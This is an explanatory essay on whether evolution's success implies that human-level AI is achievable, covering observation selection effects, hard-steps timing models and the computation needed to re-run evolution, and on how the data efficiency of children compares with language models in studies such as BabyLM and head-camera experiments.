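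Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, gave an early version of this argument. He reasoned that nature and technology face the same kind of search. The number of ways to arrange a set of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so trying them all is hopeless. But searching in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to animals, means solving only a small problem at a time. Engineers also work in stages. Moravec concluded that designing something as good as what has evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". He expected computers to become a million times more powerful within ten years and thought human equivalence might follow soon after. He was badly wrong about the date, but his argument about searching in stages does not depend on it.

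John McCarthy was unconvinced by a related essay of Moravec's. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This favours engineers, who can use designs that evolution could not reach. But he saw no guarantee that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence, even on machines a billion times more powerful.

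Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, so can we before long. He noted that a critic might object that evolution needed enormous luck, so he reworded the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This excludes extraordinary luck by assumption. The rewording clarifies the argument, but someone still has to show that the luck was not extraordinary.

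### Two versions of the argument

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines whether evolution's success shows that engineers can build human-level AI. It distinguishes two versions of the argument, both of which assume that producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.

- **The difficulty version.** If the problem was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers, who will therefore probably solve it before long by some method or other.
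- **The re-run version.** Engineers will before long have computers fast enough to repeat, in a reasonable time, as much selection as went into human intelligence. They can then produce intelligent programs by artificial evolution.

The difficulty version depends mainly on the step from evolution to engineers. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treat evolution's performance as an upper bound on difficulty, because people have theory and foresight. Supersonic flight and nuclear fission, for example, are hard for evolution but were fairly easy for twentieth-century engineers. However, evolution has had more time and larger numbers to work with, and the speed-up from intelligent search may vary from problem to problem. We cannot learn from the history of life how good AI researchers are, so this step needs other evidence. And as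 Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone who is confident enough in the researchers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

The re-run version doesn't depend on the same confidence in human ingenuity, but it requires a great deal of computing power. Both versions fail if evolution succeeded only by luck.

### Why every observer finds that evolution succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In one, small improvements turn simple nervous systems into human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life.

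Intelligent observers will find that evolution produced them whether it produces intelligence often or almost never, since planets where it failed have no such observers. Because of this observation selection effect, evolution's success on Earth is much weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce.

Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, and we would not expect to find it on Earth if it were very hard to evolve, so it probably isn't very hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because creatures who can ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on their planet however hard it was to evolve.

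### What can people infer from their own existence?

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect, and the two leading rules give very different answers. Shulman and Bostrom explain them with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

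Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. Before you learn the number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that the number is low, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because a low number is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you learn the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that the number is low exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

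SSA favours worlds where a larger proportion of observers are in your position, while SIA favours worlds with more such observers. Suppose the observers are the members of evolved civilisations. In both of Shulman and Bostrom's worlds, all of them come from planets where evolution succeeded, so under SSA our existence favours neither world. Under SIA, the world where intelligence is easy to evolve becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, because it contains that many times more people like us.

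SIA would therefore rescue the evolutionary argument, and Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to it. But SIA supports the argument almost regardless of the evidence. Even if biology made it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence is very hard to evolve, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars to win a cent that it is not so hard. SIA also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, provided that this had any chance of being true to begin with. Many people see such results as a reason to reject SIA.

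Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a more moderate conclusion. They treat a person's evidence as two facts together: that she exists, and that a random draw from all observers would pick her. A larger population makes her existence more likely and her selection less likely by the same factor, so its size cancels out. What remains is the probability that the universe contains any observers at all:

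P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Here *N* is the number of places where life could arise and *p* is the chance that observers evolve at any one of them. P is close to 1 when *p* is much larger than 1/*N*, and close to 0 when *p* is much smaller. So our existence shows only that *p* is probably not far below 1/*N*.

Our existence is evidence against the most extreme odds. If the chance of intelligent life evolving on a habitable planet were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a universe with 10²⁴ such planets would almost certainly have no observers. Such odds are credible only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, which it may be. But this gives engineers little reassurance, because odds of one in 10²⁰ would easily fit a universe with 10²⁴ habitable planets, and evolution would then need about 10²⁰ of them for each success.

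### What does the timing show?

The selection effect guarantees that we find at least one case in which evolution produced human-level intelligence, but it doesn't determine when that happened. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce people, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion.

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter found it suspicious that intelligence took a time comparable to the Sun's lifetime to evolve on Earth. The speed of evolution and the Sun's lifetime have no obvious connection, so the typical time that intelligence takes to evolve is probably much shorter or much longer than the time available. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so most planets like ours run out of time, and intelligence tends to evolve late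 on the few where it evolves at all.

The timing also limits how many lucky steps there were. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to people who each have one hour to pick several locks in a row by trial and error, when we hear only about those who finish. Suppose evolution had to pass *n* hard steps, each usually taking longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets that finish, the share that finish within a fraction *f* of the habitable period is about *fⁿ*. People appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, about 0.8⁷ = 21% of successful planets would finish that early, the figure Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson. With 100 hard steps, the share would be about two in ten billion.

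So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This helps AI engineers, who can skip many of the earlier candidate steps. For instance, they don't need to invent multicellular life, since they already have computers.

But the timing doesn't put an upper limit on how hard each step was. In Hanson's comparison, among people who finished within the hour, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years would show similar opening times. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, applied this reasoning to the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They found that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime,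 perhaps by many powers of ten. Their result depends partly on starting assumptions that treat every power of ten for the waiting times as equally likely. They also acknowledge that it would fail if something other than rare chance events explained the long delays.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose such an explanation. On their account, each development had to wait for the right conditions on Earth, as animals had to wait for oxygen, and there may have been no hard steps at all. A development that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times in lineages that later died out, or its first occurrence may have prevented later ones. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, most of the delay is irrelevant to AI, because engineers don't have to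 wait for those conditions to develop.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that the genetic code and symbolic language really were hard steps. In both cases, a code is useless until something can interpret it, so the code and its interpreter had to develop together. The paper supports this conjecture with mathematical models but does not measure the odds of either step. If it is correct, one of the hard steps, symbolic language, came very close to the appearance of humans, in the stretch of evolution that matters most for AI.

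### Clever animals on other branches

The selection effect requires only that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, so clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life are evidence that some steps toward intelligence are easy to evolve. Moravec used this evidence in 1976, when he described an octopus that pulled the cork out of a sunken fishbowl to get at a lobster.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. Our common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and can pass the mirror test of self-recognition.

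Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from early nervous systems to fairly sophisticated animal minds was probably not extremely hard, but they give three reasons for caution. Animals with such minds all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have evolved only once, by great luck. An octopus's brain may work in a way that cannot scale up to human level, just as a chess program cannot grow into a general intelligence. And no other living species has reached human level, so the step from these animal minds to human intelligence may be the hard one. The absence of other such species is weak evidence, however, because the first species to reach human level may prevent others from following, and all our closest relatives in the human family are extinct.

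They conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but don't defeat it. SIA supports the argument strongly. SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support, because the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. This conclusion seems fair for the difficulty version of the argument, but the re-run version has a further problem.

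### What would it cost to run evolution again?

Testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution. To test a brain, a computer may have to simulate it while it develops and learns, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed from the number of neurons in the world. They left out evolution before nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

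About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has roughly 10⁵ neurons, and if we take that as a generous average, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵. Human brains hardly affect the total, since before agriculture all of humanity had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, meaning 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of the neuron's life. To fit a billion years into one, the computer must also run a billion times faster than nature:

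10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s, kept up for a year

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron and raises the total to about 10⁴⁰. More detailed models raise it to as much as 10⁴⁴, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's published range. The bottom of that range is 10³¹, but their own figures give a minimum of about 10³⁴, because the least demanding models they mention need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple model.

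The error affects their claim that a century of progress would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the K computer's speed by about 10¹⁵, to about 10³¹ FLOP/s. That is roughly the minimum they published, so the claim hardly holds for that figure. It does hold for the corrected minimum of 10³⁴ FLOP/s, which would still be far out of reach.

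Progress since then has been faster. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt. If each chip uses one or two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and performs a few times 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, the total is around 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is 100,000 times the K computer's speed, although much of the gain comes from lower precision and from using far more chips. Even so, such a data centre would need 10¹⁶ years to do the 10³⁷ FLOP/s calculation, or about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

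### Why the savings are so uncertain

Engineers could avoid evolution's waste. Natural selection favors traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and the benefits of intelligence often don't make up for the extra energy and slower growth it requires. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it can use what it has learned. Much selection acts on the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could select directly for reasoning, use steadily harder tests, and reject a poor candidate without simulating its whole life.

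Shulman and Bostrom say that these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. It would take a saving of 16 orders to bring 10³⁷ down to what a data centre of 2026 could do in a year. A saving of 10 would leave the project hopeless, while a saving of 25 would bring it well within the data centre's capacity, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

The uncertainty is so large partly because reductions in computation multiply. Three shortcuts that each cut the computation a thousandfold would together cut it a billionfold if they remove different waste, but only a thousandfold if they all remove the same waste. Another reason is that nobody can measure how much of past selection favoured intelligence. The estimate also covers only brains, not bodies or surroundings. Simulating these would add little if intelligence evolves just as well in a simple game world, but a physically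 realistic world could take far more computation than the brains. Robots in the real world would avoid that computation, but they cannot run faster than real time, so important developments might take them millions of years.

Luck could matter more than any of this. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10²⁰ planets with life, an engineer who copied evolution faithfully would need about 10²⁰ runs to expect one success.

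### Have trained networks made the re-run version irrelevant?

The leading AI companies have largely used machine learning instead of artificial evolution. When engineers train a neural network, they calculate how a small change to each connection would affect the network's errors, then adjust all the connections at once in the direction that reduces them. A mutation is a random change, and selection acts only on how well the whole organism does. Evolutionary search is still used, in a much more efficient form. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models make educated guesses about how to change a program, and the system keeps the versions that score well.

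The history of flight suggests that engineers may not need to repeat nature's search. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes the argument that people might have to breed flying machines over many generations of crashes, because that is roughly how birds came about, but the Wright brothers needed only a few years of experiments.

Yet the success of trained networks does not show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Language models learn from text written by people, whose minds had already evolved. If Prokopenko and colleagues are right that language was one of the hard steps, engineers avoided repeating it by training networks on the result. Even so, some researchers use the amount of computation evolution used as an upper limit when forecasting how much AI could require.

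The difficulty version of the argument adds that brains came from a process with no understanding of intelligence, which is evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineers first need an adequate mathematical model of it. But one success doesn't show how often evolution failed to produce intelligence on other planets. Crows and octopuses evolved intelligence independently of us, which suggests that luck played a limited role between the first nervous systems and clever animals. For the step from clever animals to human-level intelligence, we have only our own example, and we were bound to observe it however unlikely it was, because we wouldn't exist otherwise.

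## Do brains learn from less data than machines?

A child learns to speak from the talk of a few people nearby, while a language model learns from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, nearly all of it written by people. Some critics conclude that the brain is a different kind of learner from the machines engineers are building, so its existence is little evidence that those machines will achieve general intelligence. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science website, argues that today's systems "don't learn the way a general intelligence would". Even a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear only 105 million words by the age of four, a figure the essay treats as absurdly high.

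The objection is about data efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. To judge it, we have to measure how much experience a child gets, and the result depends heavily on whether we count words or bytes.

### Counting words

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, estimated that children are likely to hear at most around a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and about 200 million by twenty (Frank, 2023). The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* uses 100 million words as a rough figure for what children hear by the age of 13.

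Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, but most leading companies keep their totals secret. In a set of notes titled *Model Distillation*, the data scientist Tho Le (2025) calculates that someone reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens.

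This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the child and the model end up with different skills. Llama 3 can write computer code and answer questions about organic chemistry in several languages, which no 13-year-old can do. A fair comparison would measure how much data each needs to learn the same skill. The ratio also leaves out everything a child sees, touches and does.

### Counting bytes

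Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before starting his own company, counts what comes in through the eyes. About two million nerve fibres connect the eyes to the brain, and he credits each with roughly one byte a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. By this estimate, a small child has taken in as much data as the largest language model.

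The figure depends on the data rate assumed for each nerve fibre. In an earlier version, recorded in Le's notes, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the biggest models. The lower rate is closer to physiological measurements. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals in guinea pig retinas and extrapolated to about 10 million bits a second for a human eye, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes.

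A bigger problem is that bytes measure the size of a signal, not how much anyone can learn from it. A baby who stares at the ceiling for a minute receives 120 megabytes by LeCun's count, as much as the text of 200 novels, and nearly all of it repeats the previous second. Text is far denser because a writer has already picked out what matters, and can report in one sentence what took an engineer ten years to discover. LeCun agrees that video is redundant but considers this an advantage, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs regularities. He has a point, since video shows things that people rarely write down, such as how a cup slides when someone pushes it. But that benefit depends on what the video shows, and we can learn little about that from the total of 10¹⁴ bytes.

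Studies of blind children test how much this visual data contributes to language. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who used words such as "look" sensibly at about three. When they asked her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands. Erin Campbell and colleagues later compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, most of them toddlers, with those of more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with a lot of variation, but they knew the same kinds of words.

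So vision helps children learn their first words, but they can learn a language without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data that LeCun counts. Blind children still have touch, hearing and people who respond to them, and some of that may be essential. A reader commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that any comparison of sensory data should include blind and deafblind people and count the images that leading models train on. With both corrections, the byte count does not explain why children need so few words.

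### Training models on a child's share of words

Researchers can test the objection directly by giving a model no more language than a child gets. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited them to train the best model they can on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply text, but entrants may assemble their own. In 2025 about 29 million of the 100 million words in the supplied text were transcripts of conversations with children, and the rest came from children's books, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation. Entrants could show the model each word up to ten times, because dozens or hundreds of repetitions would be implausible for a child, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

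One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. By the age of five, children have heard roughly 50 million words and handle syntax much as adults do.

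Models therefore come fairly close to people on this test with a human amount of text, so the ratio of 110,000 is the wrong measure of the gap for basic grammar. Trillions of extra tokens make little difference to the score. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the small models did about as well as a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that scored 79% on one kind of sentence with words like "herself", while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 50%. The small model had trained on 100 million tokens, including a few added examples of suitable sentences.

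The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. An English speaker turns "The boy who is smiling can swim" into the question "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, "can", to the front. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. That rule works for most of the short sentences that children hear, but here it would produce "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat guessing on questions. Networks trained only on conversations with children tended to follow the simpler rule.

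The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children get such rules right from little evidence because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers thought large language models refuted him, since those models succeed without a built-in grammar. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models don't refute Chomsky because they succeed only with far more text than a human could encounter. The failure of small models doesn't prove him right either, because a better learner without innate grammar might still succeed.

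Knowledge of the world is even harder to learn from the amount of language a child hears. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on conversations from 20 families, first separately and then together. A model trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67% on a simple grammar test but only 50%, the same as guessing, on a test of telling plausible everyday situations from implausible ones. More text helps only a little. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), a BabyLM entry, training on 100 million words raised the score on the full version of this plausibility test from 52% to 55%. Children presumably learn most of this knowledge by watching and handling things, which is the part of LeCun's argument that still holds.

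Progress in the challenge has been uneven. In 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner on the language tasks. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the fourth round would add a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (2026), which ranked first in that track when its developers submitted it, learned from text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Qwenfant kept to the word limit, but the larger model was trained on vastly more text. Parents simplify their speech too, so this kind of help is legitimate, but the result is stronger evidence for the value of good data than for efficient learning.

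The learning curves also differ in shape. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Frank found that children learn more from each additional amount of language than they did from the last. Language models get constant proportional returns, even when trained on speech addressed to children. Unlike these models, children seem to become better learners with practice.

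### Through a child's eyes

Other researchers have put cameras on children's heads and trained networks on the recordings. In a 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a single child. They trained a network to produce similar numerical descriptions for a video frame and the sentence an adult was saying at that moment, and different descriptions for frames and sentences that did not belong together. They then tested whether the network could pick which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". It did well with pictures from the child's own surroundings and modestly with unfamiliar photographs.

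Lake told Scientific American that models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise. The result from one child might have been a fluke, so Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, using about 500 hours of video from three children and training a separate network for each. All three networks learned to connect words with objects, though some children's recordings produced better results than others.

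*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. It separated learning to see from learning which words go with which things, which earlier networks had to learn together. Some networks had a vision system already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet, and others had one trained only on the children's videos. With internet-trained vision, the best network picked the right photograph 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The networks with child-trained vision did far worse, whatever the amount of data.

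Once a network can process images well, it can learn the names of common objects from a few thousand hours of video of family life. Only 10 to 16% of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame, so most were no help. A network trained on those 10 to 16% alone scored 88.8%. Lin, Rust and colleagues, who launched a competition in 2026 for models that learn language from infants' video, also found that it matters a great deal whether the words match the scene.

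Hour for hour, these networks sometimes learn at least as efficiently as children. A child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, so 2,441 hours is roughly seven months of experience. One-year-olds have had more than that and still know few of the test words, but they improve quickly in their second year. Frank and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including better memory, better attention and a growing ability to work out what other people mean, but can only speculate about which of these matter. The networks' lead over one-year-olds depends on vision learned from 1.7 billion internet photographs, more than any child could have seen.

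A central question is therefore whether a network can learn to see from a child's experience, and the answers so far are mixed. Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video, without labels or built-in assumptions specific to vision. Aw (2025), in *Learning visual cognition*, used 800 hours, about a fifth of a child's waking hours in a year. The resulting models could judge depth, predict how objects would move and reason about whether objects are solid, without training on those tasks.

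Aw, Kotar and colleagues developed this approach further in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026). Their model learns to predict how a scene will change, and it represents what things look like separately from how they move. Researchers can get other abilities out of it by changing its input. For instance, they can find out which patches of an image belong to one object by shifting one patch and seeing which others the model predicts will move with it. The model is designed for efficiency, and its success suggests that machines can learn more from children's videos than the poor results of standard vision networks would indicate.

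### Buying efficiency with computation

Computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text, so AI companies also have a reason to want models that learn from less data. Researchers have begun to study how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text if computation is unlimited.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines several known techniques. The model has far more parameters than usual for the amount of data and trains on the same text repeatedly, with safeguards against merely memorising it. The researchers also train several models independently and average their predictions, because separately trained models make different mistakes. They estimate that at 200 million tokens the combined techniques would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* achieved a larger gain, with a set of models that learned as much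 from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion.

A tenfold reduction in data is impressive for a few weeks' work, and it was achieved with about as much data as a person gets in childhood. It shows that the standard training method wastes data because data has been plentiful. But both projects mainly measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it can talk as well as a five-year-old. They also used much more computation to reduce the data needed. The brain may do the same if neurons do more computing than most researchers assume, which would be a difference in hardware.

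### Did evolution do the pre-training?

Pre-training is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. A common reply to the data objection is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution were a pre-training phase for people, and childhood is only the short final stage.

The reply can't mean that evolution stored the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, for a total of 775 megabytes. An adult brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 86 billion neurons a synapse connects to. A full list would take up:

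10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and it leaves out how strong each connection is.

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this limit the "genomic bottleneck". It hardly affects a roundworm, whose wiring of 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses could be described in about 63,000 bits, a tiny part of its genome. In larger animals, the genome has to contain rules for wiring instead of a full list of connections. One such rule might be that neurons of one type connect to nearby neurons of another. Zador thinks these rules can still give an animal a great deal of ability at birth, since a foal can walk within hours and a spider hunts without being taught. In his view, training an artificial network is more like evolution than like anything an animal does in its lifetime. The bottleneck may even be useful, because a small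 genome has to keep what works in general and has no room for details that helped one ancestor on one occasion.

In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea by using a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of a much larger artificial network. The small network received a description of two artificial neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. Although this compressed the large network by several orders of magnitude, the large network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one before any training of its own. So a short set of rules can encode a skill, at least for the fairly simple tasks they tried.

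The rival view is that the genome mostly supplies a way of learning and a set of goals. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argues that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out with no useful knowledge and learns from scratch. In his account, the brainstem and hypothalamus have hard-wired drives and reactions that steer this learning. A newborn's tendency to look at face-like patterns would be an example. It gives the cortex plenty of practice with faces, but the baby still has to learn who each person is.

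Experiments with ferrets support the idea that the cortex learns in a general way. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use the rewired region to detect light. But the cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex, so the region was not a completely blank slate. The views that the brain relies on general learning and that it relies on inborn skill overlap a good deal, and the balance may vary between species. A foal has to run on its first day, so it needs more inborn skill than a human baby, who has years to learn.

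Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, proposed a way to tell the two explanations apart in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution could have prepared us very well for both. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home. But our ancestors were not selected for mathematics or programming. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he argued, the likely reason is that they "might have just better machine learning, period".

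The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a new skill can draw on old ones. Reading is only a few thousand years old, and it uses brain areas that evolved for recognising objects. Mathematics may similarly depend on an inherited sense of quantity and space. Sutskever himself thinks evolution may have supplied a hard-wired sense of whether things are going well. AI researchers call this a value function, an estimate of how good a situation is before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever mentioned a patient who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The patient still did well on tests but took hours to choose a pair of socks.

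Evolution explains part of the gap, but it cannot have given people the equivalent of a language model's pre-training. Pre-training fills a network with facts about history, law and computer code, and a genome smaller than many phone apps has no room for anything comparable. What people inherit must be compact. This is encouraging for engineers, because it means a small set of rules can specify an excellent learner, provided there is a body to build it. But they can't infer from this how hard those rules are to find, since evolution may have been lucky.

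### Learning on the job

People keep learning after they leave school. Demis Hassabis has complained in interviews that current AI systems lack this continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting knowledge and skills during use. A company normally trains a model and then releases it with parameters that stay fixed until the next version. Training it further on each day's work is risky because a neural network tends to lose what it learned before when it learns something new. Researchers have known about this problem, which they call catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s.

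Sutskever thinks the word "AGI" has led people to overlook the importance of continual learning. He told Patel that people coined the term as the opposite of narrow AI, and pre-training then seemed to produce AGI because more of it made models better at almost everything. Researchers came to picture a finished system that can already do every job. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", since a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn it. He would aim instead for something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

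Trained models learn quickly in one sense, because they can pick up a new task from instructions and examples in their input without any change to their parameters. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later experiments by other researchers suggested that such models benefit mostly from the sample translations and little from the grammar explanations. Even so, a few hundred pages is very little data for learning to translate.

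This fast learning has two limits. First, it requires a lot of slow learning beforehand. Charpentier and colleagues note that the internal mechanism behind it appears only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, many times what any child hears. Second, what the model learns this way is lost when the session ends. Developers get around this by having AI agents write notes and look them up later. That works well for facts, such as which currency a customer wants on invoices. Skills such as riding a bicycle are harder to write down, so notes help less with them.

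Some researchers are trying to make the learning continuous. *Scaling cross-situational word learning* and most other head-camera experiments show a network the same scenes many times in random order, and one critic, Jeffrey Bowers, argues that this invalidates any conclusion about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses this with a method that trains on a child's video as a single stream, in the order the child experienced it.

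There is much less evidence about agents in everyday use. Companies can show that their products remember things, but that alone doesn't demonstrate lasting skill. A good test would compare an agent that has spent six months in a job with a fresh copy that has the same notes, on problems the notes don't cover. If the experienced agent did no better, it would have learned only what it wrote down. Few such results have been published, so Hassabis's complaint still stands with regard to lasting changes to the model.

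### Does human-level AI have to learn as efficiently as people?

A machine can learn very inefficiently and still perform as well as people do. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, after training on about 40 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 11,000 years to play that many. Where a computer can generate its own practice and check the results, learning inefficiently mostly just uses more money and electricity.

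Learning from little data matters more where experience is scarce. A new employee has to learn the habits of one office from a few weeks of watching colleagues. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice, with no score at the end of each trip. Nobody can supply a million examples of a job that exists in only one company. In such cases, learning fast is part of doing the job well, and a system that can't do it falls short of human level, however much it already knows.

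The data gap therefore weakens the claim that engineers can reach human level just by training today's models on more text. They are running short of human text, and models trained on a child-sized amount of it still fail at things five-year-olds can do. Sutskever also doubted in 2025 that making everything 100 times bigger would transform the results. This evidence doesn't prove the claim wrong, because companies already add other kinds of training and the gap in basic grammar is much smaller than the raw totals suggest.

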